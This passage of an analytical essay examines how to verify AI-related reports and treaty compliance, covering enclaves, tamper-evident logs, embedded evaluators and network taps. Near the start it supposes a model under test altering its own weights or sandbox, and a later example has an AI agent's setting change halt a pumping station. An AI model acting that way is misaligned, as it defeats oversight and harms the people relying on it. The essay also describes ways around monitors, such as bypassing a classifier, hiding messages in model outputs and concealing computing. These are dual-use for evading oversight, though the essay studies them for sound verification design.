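Every update to the weights needs a new audit. Changes during a run are harder to catch. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if a model under test altered its own weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. A measurement taken at launch would not show such a change, so the system would have to keep measuring itself while it ran.

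Attested serving is also hard for the largest models. The Gemini pilots used a single GPU, and Trask, Messing and colleagues leave encrypted clusters of many GPUs to future work. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares enclaves with two alternatives. In the first, several parties rerun the computation and compare answers, but most of them must be honest and the program must give the same output every time. The second is a cryptographic proof. A system like FlashProve could connect a reply to the audited weights if the audit certificate identified the weights in the form the proof uses.

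Without any of these, an evaluator can buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat some of its tests. If the company uses a different model for 5% of requests, sixty random checks would include at least one of those requests about 95% of the time. But the evaluator would have to recognize the other model from a single reply, and the company must not be able to tell the evaluator from other customers. The company also sees every prompt sent this way, so the evaluator needs a supply of expendable prompts.

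Attested serving is stronger because the bank can check every reply it receives, but the bank learns nothing about other customers' replies. Neither method covers a model the company uses only internally, since no customer can check it. An evaluator would need access to the company's systems, for instance through staff placed at the company.

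## Reports from AI companies to regulators

An outside evaluator needs an AI company's permission to enter its systems, but a regulator can demand access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel makers of general-purpose AI models to answer its questions, whereas before it could only ask. Here the regulator is the monitor and the AI company is the monitored party. But the company's records contain a lot of other people's text, including the bank's chats, and the bank has no say in what the company hands over.

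### What the law lets authorities see

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers here. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the technical documents a company must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Companies face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the rest. *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, evaluate a model directly to investigate EU-wide risks, or to assess compliance when the company's documents aren't enough.

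Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, evaluators may get access to the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is reasonable, because a company that could read the test questions could prepare for them. But it may leave the company with no record of its own of what the evaluators opened. A possible compromise, which the regulation doesn't mention, is a log with sealed entries. An outside party could hold the key until the evaluation was over, and the company could then read what had happened.

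The limits on the regulator are legal duties. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, must keep them secure and must delete them once they no longer need them. The company has no technical way to check that authorities comply, much like the bank under an ordinary contract.

Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to makers of the most advanced models. Those that sign promise to give the AI Office a detailed report on each new model, redacted only where national security law requires it, and to report serious incidents.

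In the United States, California and New York have passed their own reporting laws, both of which depend on the company's own account of events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority. The largest developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

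None of these texts requires a company to attest a report or to keep a tamper-evident log. The Commission does require a qualified electronic signature on documents that companies send it. The signature shows who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the company arrived at its figures. The code lists "privacy-preserving logging" as one possible way to monitor a model after release. It also calls for attested enclaves, "as appropriate", to protect a company's unreleased model weights, but this use doesn't show the AI Office that a report is true.

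### A monthly count of misuse flags

To see what attestation could add, suppose the AI company tells the AI Office each month how many conversations its classifier flagged as serious misuse, and the figure for November is 1,240. No law mentioned here requires such a count. Under the closest provision in the code, incident reports should include related patterns from monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. But the July regulation lets the Commission set up real-time data feeds and invite companies to propose how the feeds should work, so a company could offer one.

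With an ordinary report, an employee types 1,240 into a form. An attested version might work like this:

1. The company and the AI Office agree on a classifier, the score at which a flag counts as serious, and a short counting program.
2. An enclave runs the classifier on each conversation. It adds an entry to a tamper-evident log with the time, the classifier's version, the verdict and a code that lets the customer find the entry. The entry contains no text from the conversation.
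3. Every hour, the company sends the AI Office the log's latest tree head, the signed hash that fixes all the entries so far.
4. On 1 December, a second enclave reads November's entries, checks them against the tree heads and counts the serious flags.
5. The enclave releases the total, signed together with its own measurement and the last tree head of the month.

If the hardware is sound, the AI Office knows that the agreed program produced the number from the logged entries, and that the company didn't alter an entry after sending the tree head that covered it. The company can also show the bank that the report released none of the bank's text, because the counting program never receives the conversations and a whole number below about a million carries at most 20 bits.

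The second step matters because if the company's ordinary servers ran the classifier and wrote the verdicts, the counting enclave would add up those verdicts even if they were false.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a more general prototype. An enclave runs public code on a confidential dataset, model or program and signs a certificate of the result, which a regulator can verify later without seeing the material. The certificate can also record facts that exist only while the program runs, such as its location and energy use. Akkus and Rimac expect this to make audits faster and cheaper than sending in human experts. However, they assume that nobody breaks the enclave, and they leave physical attacks out of scope, although an AI company reporting from its own data centre has the physical access needed to attempt them.

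### Missing entries and wrong flags

Even with perfect hardware, the total covers only the conversations that reached the classifier. If the company sent 2% of its traffic through servers that bypassed the classifier, the count would fall from 1,240 to about 1,215, a drop too small to look suspicious.

The AI Office could look for such gaps by opening accounts under ordinary names, sending test conversations and asking for proof that each has an entry. If the company left out 2% of conversations at random, 150 tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The tests would find nothing if the company had left out only the conversations of one large customer or of its own staff. Comparing the number of entries with the company's bills would help detect the large customer's missing conversations, but not those from free accounts or internal use.

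Readers also can't tell from the count whether the flags were correct. If 800 of November's 300 million conversations involved serious misuse, a classifier that catches 80% of the misuse and wrongly flags one conversation in 500,000 will produce 640 correct flags and about 600 false ones, for a total of 1,240. In December the company installs a better classifier, which catches 90% and wrongly flags one in a million. With the same traffic and misuse, the total drops to 1,020. Although every signature is valid, a reader who compares the two reports will think misuse has fallen by 18%.

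Enclaves could partly solve this problem. The company could run both classifiers on December's conversations inside an enclave and release both totals, so the AI Office could tell a change in misuse from a change in the classifier. The AI Office could also supply test conversations with known answers and receive only the error rates, but real attackers may not write like the people who wrote the test. To check directly whether the 1,240 flags were right, someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations, which means some customer text leaves the enclave.

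### When people decide what counts as an incident

An incident report is harder to prove than a count, because people have to decide whether there is anything to report. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines run from when companies learn that their model was involved. They must also report cases where they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm.

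Suppose an AI agent at a water company changes a setting and a pumping station stops for nine hours. The water company mentions this in a support request on Monday, and the AI company's safety team reads the agent's transcript on Thursday. A good log can prove which version of the model was running, when the support request arrived, and that the transcript hasn't changed since the AI company recorded it. It can't settle whether the agent caused the stoppage or an engineer should have caught the mistake, whether a nine-hour stoppage is "serious and irreversible", or whether anyone at the AI company understood the problem on Monday. If the AI company's staff decide that the case doesn't qualify, the AI Office may never learn of the incident.

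The company could make these decisions easier to check by logging them too. Each of the most serious flags would open a case, and staff would have to record within a fixed time whether they had reported it and why. The AI Office could then read a random sample of the rejected cases. If staff had rejected 200 cases, ten of them wrongly, a sample of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the ten. The program that draws the sample should use a random number from the AI Office, so the company can't influence which cases are chosen. The same method would improve the code's existing requirement for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. The company picks those samples, and the AI Office can't tell whether it picked them randomly.

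The introduction to the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) warns that companies can't rely on reconstructing an incident afterwards, because the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice the incident. The chapter therefore asks companies to track such information beforehand and keep their documentation for at least five years. But a log covers only the systems connected to it, so it won't contain a phone conversation between two managers about the pumping station.

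Unlike the monthly count, the final report on an incident usually has to include private text, because the company must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's harmful output. The company may redact whatever other EU laws require it to protect. It could hash each passage of the transcript separately, together with a random value so that nobody can guess a short passage from its hash, and put the hash in place of each passage it withholds. The AI Office could then count the missing passages and, if it later obtained one, confirm that it was the original.

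### Evaluators inside the company

People who work inside a company can more easily find missing entries and questionable decisions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

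OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners holds for access but not for authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't send them home, whereas these evaluators are there because the companies invited them. Their access to the work is nevertheless much broader than anything a monthly number could convey:

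| Question | Attested count | Evaluators on site |
|---|---|---|
| Does the total match the log? | Proved, if the hardware is sound | They can repeat the count |
| Did some conversations bypass the log? | Test accounts may reveal it | They can trace the traffic and question engineers |
| Were the flags right? | Error rates on test conversations | They can read flagged conversations, if their access includes them |
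| Does customer text stay private? | Yes, if the hardware is sound | It depends on contracts and the evaluators' discretion |
| Can an outsider check the answer? | Yes | Only by trusting the evaluators and what the company lets them publish |

The two methods work well together. Evaluators could confirm that all the servers feed the log, which would then keep running when the evaluators were busy elsewhere. Hashing a report passage by passage would let readers see how much a company had cut from it. If the evaluators logged the hashes before the company made its redactions, the AI Office could request the full report under Article 91 and check that it matched the hashes.

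The code also sets rules for independent evaluators who test models already on the market. The company may not train on their prompts without permission or retaliate against them for publishing. Its disclosure procedure may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 have stricter confidentiality obligations. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company in at least the previous 12 months. An organization already embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore have trouble qualifying to examine that company for the Commission.

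### Whether enclaves favour the provider

In *Enclaves in the Clouds*, Singh, Cobbe and colleagues object that enclaves, though marketed to customers, greatly benefit the cloud providers that offer them. After a leak, a provider can point to its enclaves as evidence that someone else was at fault. Enclaves also attract customers who would otherwise find the cloud too risky. And if regulators treat enclaves as best practice, the few largest providers will find it easiest to comply, which strengthens their hold on the market. Singh and colleagues see a precedent in the "trusted computing" of the early 2000s, which critics attacked for letting vendors control what people could do on their own machines.

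Attested reports could favour AI companies in a similar way. The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient, and it may request only what is strictly necessary. A company could argue that a proven count makes both the evaluation and the underlying records unnecessary. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office would have strong evidence that the count was 1,240 but couldn't examine the classifier used to produce it. The argument has limits, because the AI Office can investigate EU-wide risks even if the company's documents are sufficient.

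Before the July regulation, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the balance was wrong because regulators must meet a high threshold while companies can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. The regulation partly addresses this complaint. The Commission can now make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. However, this rule governs what the Commission may share with others from its case files, not what the company must hand over to the Commission.

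Singh and colleagues also answer much of the objection. Customers can use attestation to check a provider's promises and take action if it breaks them. Enclaves could also make audit records more trustworthy and support reporting to authorities, a use they considered underexplored. Whether the public benefits depends largely on who sets the terms. If the AI Office chooses the question, approves the program and checks the attestation itself, it gains new evidence. It should also keep the right to examine what the number is based on. If the company controls all these steps and offers the result in place of access, the objection seems right to me.

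### What Sweden's data protection authority concluded

Monitors also have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whenever the conversations they read contain personal data. *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026), by Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examines how much an enclave helps with compliance. It concerns a planned service in which Volvo's trucks would send camera footage to enclaves run by a mobile network operator, because the trucks' own computers aren't powerful enough to process it. The footage may show other road users. Ericsson and CanaryBit supply the software.

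IMY concluded that an enclave can be one of the technical safeguards that Article 32 of the GDPR calls for, because it lets an organization verify what it would otherwise have to trust. But using an enclave doesn't guarantee compliance. Faulty code, poor configuration or confusion about who is responsible can undo the protection, and everyone still depends on the chip maker.

IMY gave particular weight to who checks the attestation and who holds the keys. Volvo would do both. In many commercial services, the cloud provider owns the machines and also issues the attestations, so customers still rely largely on its assurances. The bank could assess any monitoring service by whether customers can check the attestation themselves as well as hold the keys.

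The arrangement could change the operator's legal role. A company that handles personal data on another's behalf is normally a *processor*, with legal duties. IMY thought the network operator might not be one, because it could neither read the footage nor influence what happened to it. EU guidelines similarly don't count an office cleaning firm as a processor. IMY added that most commercial enclave providers would still be processors.

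An AI company that searches the bank's chats for misuse probably could not claim the same exemption, because it helps decide what the search is for. Under the EU guidelines and court rulings that IMY cites, an organization can be a *controller*, the party with primary responsibility, without having access to the data. Its status depends on its influence over the purpose and essential means of the processing. Running the monitor in an enclave may therefore protect the bank's chats without relieving the AI company of its duties.

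Singh and colleagues likewise warn that encrypted personal data often remain personal data, even for a company that can't decrypt them. IMY's more recent account is somewhat less strict. It cites EU judgments to support the view that the same information can be personal data for one organization but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

IMY is too optimistic about the technology in places. It acknowledges side-channel and hardware attacks, but describes enclave data as extremely difficult to read even for someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers had disclosed TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack, five months earlier. IMY likens an enclave to a safe that destroys its contents at the slightest deviation in its code or configuration. It recommends frequent attestation to catch such deviations quickly, but a measurement taken at launch can't reveal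 a later break-in, however often Volvo requests it.

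## Inspections between rival states

A regulator can fine an AI company that lies to it, but a state has no such power over a rival, which may control the data centre, its guards and the company that runs it. Researchers who design inspections for future AI treaties therefore borrow from nuclear arms control, where scientists have spent more than thirty years looking for a way to confirm one fact about a secret object without learning anything else.

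### A yes or no about a warhead

Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly verified the destruction of missiles and bombers, not of warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, counted only deployed strategic warheads. To verify that a rival is dismantling warheads, inspectors would need to know that the object in a container is a warhead. They could check by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal how much nuclear material it contains and how that material is arranged, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

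An *information barrier* is meant to solve this problem. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) defines it as a system of equipment and procedures that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and gives the inspector only an unclassified result, such as pass or fail.

Both sides have to trust this device. The host, which owns the warhead, fears that the device will reveal too much, perhaps through a hidden channel. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it to pass a fake. The inspector may want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has held secret data, so the host has good reason to refuse. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that thirty years of research had produced no viable system. Most designers had aimed for simplicity but ended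 up with complex electronics, including, in one case, a computer running Windows XP.

Norway and the United Kingdom began building an information barrier together in 2007. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported the first field test of two prototypes, held in June 2009. A later version measures the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and reports only whether it exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2012 the team tested this version in Scotland on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, then improved the analysis. They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to learn which version would be easier to authenticate.

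The two governments still call the device a research tool. It can recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but a result from a real weapons site is harder to interpret. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, security rules prevented the hosts from explaining how the containers were built. The Norwegian inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether someone might fool the detector, and left without a workable inspection plan.

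Kütt and Glaser built their own barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped every one. Nobody designing that chip in the 1970s could have planned a back door for a warhead inspection decades later, and it has little spare capacity in which to hide one. The computer sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a trusted reference object:

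χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in range i for the inspected object and Tᵢ the count for the reference. A large total means the objects differ. In 150 measurements of a matching object and 150 of one with a little extra radioactive caesium, the totals did not overlap. Each measurement would take two or three minutes at the radiation levels expected in an inspection. The test used small laboratory sources, not weapons material.

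Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, do away with the processor. They fire pulses of neutrons through an object and record when the neutrons reach a detector. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the uranium leaves a dip in the count at a known time after each pulse. A circuit of about 500 simple parts counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, one around the dip and one away from it. The inspector divides the first count by the second.

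The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference is about six times its statistical uncertainty. A foil of undisclosed thickness stays in the beam for both objects, so inspectors can compare the ratios without learning how much uranium either object contains. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal, and either side can X-ray them or cut them open. The team hasn't yet tested plutonium or fakes with the wrong shape, and it has no procedure for certifying the detector and cables.

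To guard against rigged equipment, the inspectors could supply several copies and let the host examine all but two, destroying them in the process. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution among n copies at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten. This is the chance that, if two copies are rigged, both survive. A single rigged copy among ten would survive one time in five, so the host may want many more than ten.

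### The case for commercial enclaves

To check what a data centre did, the inspector's equipment may have to rerun a large model or judge whether a conversation broke a rule. Both tasks require chips with billions of transistors, so the equipment can't be built from 500 simple parts.

Gloria Z proposes starting with the enclaves companies already sell. WhatsApp's phone app checks an attestation before it sends messages, and a treaty inspector could run a similar check on every server in a data centre. The attested program would contain the treaty's rules. It might run only approved models, pass every prompt through a safety filter and log how much computing each run used. Inspectors would read the code and the attestations, but not the users' chats. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

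The main attraction is that customers already pay for private AI, so companies have their own reasons to extend enclaves to clusters of GPUs, publish their code and fix security holes. Governments would not have to force a separate system on these companies.

But commercial enclaves are designed for a milder opponent, such as a cloud provider that cuts corners. A treaty inspector has to worry about a state that owns the building, can open the servers long before anyone visits and may have influence over the chip maker. Such a state would try the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their promises. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by defending against opponents this powerful.

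The root of trust is also a political problem because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would have to rely on their certificates, and the US government might pressure one of them to certify a key that signs false attestations. The Chinese government would also worry that a hidden back door in the same chips could expose its models if it used them in its own data centres. Gloria Z thinks states probably won't accept a system that depends only on chip makers from one country.

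This is why she ranks the difficulty of auditing hardware above every other problem, including software flaws and incomplete measurements, which engineers know how to work on. Inspectors could visit the chip factory, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors. Attestations could require keys from several parties, which would make forgery harder but would not reveal a back door in the processor.

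Ansari (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and similarly concludes that those most needed for treaty verification, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are the least mature.

### A design with no mutually trusted chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that each state rely only on its own computers and check what the other's computers send out. The two rivals would then not need to build a processor they both trust. Both would need to inspect only simple parts that control where data go, such as an optical splitter, in which two glass fibres are fused so that light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can check a splitter with a microscope.

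The design adds *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes all the traffic, and the host keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the host has to account for them.

| Step | What happens | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture | The tap hashes blocks of traffic without interpreting them | The hashes and their time of arrival |
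| 2. Record | The host recomputes the hashes, stores the data and lists what each block contains | Labels such as "answer to a prompt", if the host shares them |
| 3. Challenge | The verifier selects hashes at random | Nothing new |
| 4. Recomputation | The host enters the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers check them against the hashes and rerun the model | Nothing |
| 5. Verdict | The computers compare their conclusions and release a result only if they agree | The challenged hashes, with any violations marked |

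The sealed facility is inside the host's data centre, so the private data never leave the site. It contains at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should come from different suppliers, so that a single flaw can't compromise them all.

Each party's most trusted computer would be very simple and much too slow to run a large model. It can send that work to an ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts. The chip receives the input but not the host's recorded answer, so even a rigged chip would have to do the computation to produce a match.

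If the data are missing or don't match their hash, the host fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the computers' results differ, the two states have to investigate. A malicious verifier could cause such a discrepancy to send itself one bit of information, so the states would agree on a maximum number of faults.

The taps also have to be safe for both sides. A tap built by the verifier might hide secrets in the timing of its hashes or in faint changes to the light. The host therefore receives the hashes first and sends them on at fixed or random times, while the verifier's equipment checks a copy to confirm the host hasn't altered them. States may not trust each other's hash functions either. For declarations of warhead stockpiles, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses this by combining an American hash standard with a Russian one.

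The host could try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work in parts of the traffic that normally hold arbitrary numbers, such as connection identifiers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that overwrites those numbers with random ones. To prevent either state from controlling the replacements, each commits to a secret number before both reveal theirs. If the host's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the gateway compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so the replacement is 1101. The replacement is random as long as at least one state chose its number randomly.

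Checking a small sample can be enough. If a fraction p of the host's records are false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. A state that wants to hide its cheating has to pass every check, so even a modest sample is a strong deterrent.

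The difficulty is deciding how to respond when a check fails. A single flipped bit ruined the certificate log Yeti 2022, and the same accident in a system used to verify a treaty would look like a violation. If states treat every error as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if they excuse errors too easily, cheaters will blame their equipment. Cankaya wants tests to establish how often honest systems fail, and an agreed procedure for deciding whether a failure was error or malice. The draft leaves others to design that procedure.

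The model's answers are the largest remaining leak. Rerunning a model on different equipment can produce slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and the host can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits. In the worst case, where the host controls every answer, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per GPU per second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

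If the host recorded details such as the software version and how many requests each chip processed together, the verifier could reproduce the original rounding exactly and would not have to tolerate deviations. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a related approach, measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. A better prediction leaves the host less room for a hidden message.

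### Computing that nobody declared

A treaty would probably allow some uses of AI chips and forbid others, so a state could honestly report its permitted work and keep quiet about the rest. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that hides 1% of its capacity:

- 1% of 10,000 GPUs is 100 GPUs
- 100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

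The figure of 10²⁴ operations is the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Real training runs use chips below their top speed, and at 40% of it the hidden run would take about 290 days. But data centres can be much larger. In one with 200,000 GPUs, 1% of the computing would reach the threshold in six days at full speed. To rule out such a run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.016% of the computing.

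Attestation can't reveal hidden work on a second virtual machine running next to the attested one. Random checks of declared work also miss it, because it isn't in the records the verifier samples.

Network taps do better because they also hash any results of hidden work that leave the data centre, and the host would have to explain those results. But a state could train a model in secret for months and send it out only once. If as much data could leak through a model's answers as Cankaya and colleagues fear, a few days would be enough to send the secret model out. The result of some hidden work, such as the answer to one military question, may be only a few bits long.

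Inspectors therefore also need to know how busy the chips were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which a data centre registers what its chips did, lets the verifier rerun part of that work, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. In Gloria Z's example, the data centre has 240,000 GPU-hours a day and the forbidden run needs about 278,000 in total. If the data centre left 1% of its GPU-hours unaccounted for each day, the forbidden run could finish within 116 days.

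This precision is hard to achieve because nobody knows exactly how long a job should take. Suppose the host reports that its jobs used 100% of the GPU-hours, but well-tuned software could have finished them in 95%. The host could use the other 5% to finish the forbidden run in 23 days, and rerunning the declared jobs would show only that their results were correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists better estimates of the optimal speed among the unsolved research problems. Power meters could help, since a chip that the host describes as idle should not draw as much power as a busy one.

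Another method is to fill the chips' spare memory with random data and demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short time. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. If the answers arrive fast enough, the random data is probably still in the spare memory, leaving no room there for a hidden model. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

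None of these methods can find a data centre that the inspectors don't know exists. In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, under the heading *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the design still needs a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed, but treated the problem as out of scope and thought its solutions would be more political than technical. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* contributes a technical method for recognizing individual GPUs by small physical differences instead of stored keys, which someone with the chip in hand might extract. The method identified up to 100% of chips correctly in small tests, but inspectors could use it only on chips they already knew about.

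Baker and colleagues would rely mainly on people to find unknown sites. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, and a large secret project would need many workers who might reveal it. How well these methods work depends on how many of the workers know what they are working on and how loyal they are. The programmes would also have to protect whistleblowers from punishment by their own governments.

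### Trust, readiness and cost

| Question | Commercial enclaves | Network taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| What must both states trust? | The chip makers' designs and keys, and that nobody has tampered with the machines | Optical parts that both can inspect, and the guards and sensors around the site |
| How ready is it? | On sale, but not secure against a state that owns the machines | Many parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system |
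| What would it cost? | A few per cent of computing capacity, plus new chips where the old ones lack the feature | The target is below 10% of the hardware's cost, and ideally 1% |
| Does it catch hidden work at a known site? | No | Only if the results leave through a tapped link |
| Does it find hidden sites? | No | No |

Cankaya and colleagues set the cost figure for network taps as a requirement, and nobody has measured the real cost. They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. A full system would also need guards, cameras and sensors for hidden radio signals at every site. The sealed facility would need the strictest protection, because it contains the verifier's computers and the host's most valuable data, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

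The network-tap design seems to me sounder than enclaves for inspections between rivals. It requires states to guard a building and inspect simple parts, which they already know how to do, whereas enclaves require them to trust a chip that neither can fully examine. Enclaves are available now, and are the better choice where the parties mainly fear carelessness or commercial cheating. Baker and colleagues would use both, along with power meters and the methods that rely on people, so that a cheater would have to defeat several independent checks. They expect that states could get around the technical checks until much more research is done.

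Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility, because the host could prove that it ran the declared computation without showing its data to any of the verifier's devices. Cankaya calls this a tentative plan B, and estimates the computing power needed from a system that took 803 GPU-seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs a day would occupy 28 GPUs. With FlashProve, one GPU could produce 3,000 proofs a day, even for a much larger model. Cankaya also lists reproducing a chip's rounding exactly inside such a proof as an open problem. Without exact reproduction, the host could still hide messages in the model's answers.

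### What open chip designs can add

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a chip's root of trust, the small component that checks the first software to run and protects the keys that identify the chip. Anyone can study the designs for mistakes or back doors, including engineers from a rival state. According to Gloria Z, companies have already put some open designs of this kind into commercial products such as Chromebooks. She says she was pessimistic about the approach until she saw how many companies supported it. She hopes chips will follow the path of encryption algorithms and the Linux operating system, which rivals share because they can all inspect the source.

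An open root of trust still leaves most of the processor closed, including the memory encryption that TEE.fail and DDRop exploited. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further, proposing an open-source security processor in the path of data entering and leaving an AI chip. It could enforce agreed rules without anyone having to trust the AI chip. This design needs new hardware, whereas network taps could be added to existing data centres.

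Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout, and that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Baker and colleagues want a method for scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the published design, but that comparison would miss this kind of sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found no single technique strong enough against a highly capable state.

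The states could use the nuclear researchers' method of destroying a random sample of chips to examine them. Sampling works well if a saboteur has to alter many chips, but poorly if altering one well-placed chip is enough. Someone must also issue the keys for a shared root of trust. If a company from one state issues them, the other state cannot tell whether a duplicate key exists, even by reading the chip's entire design.
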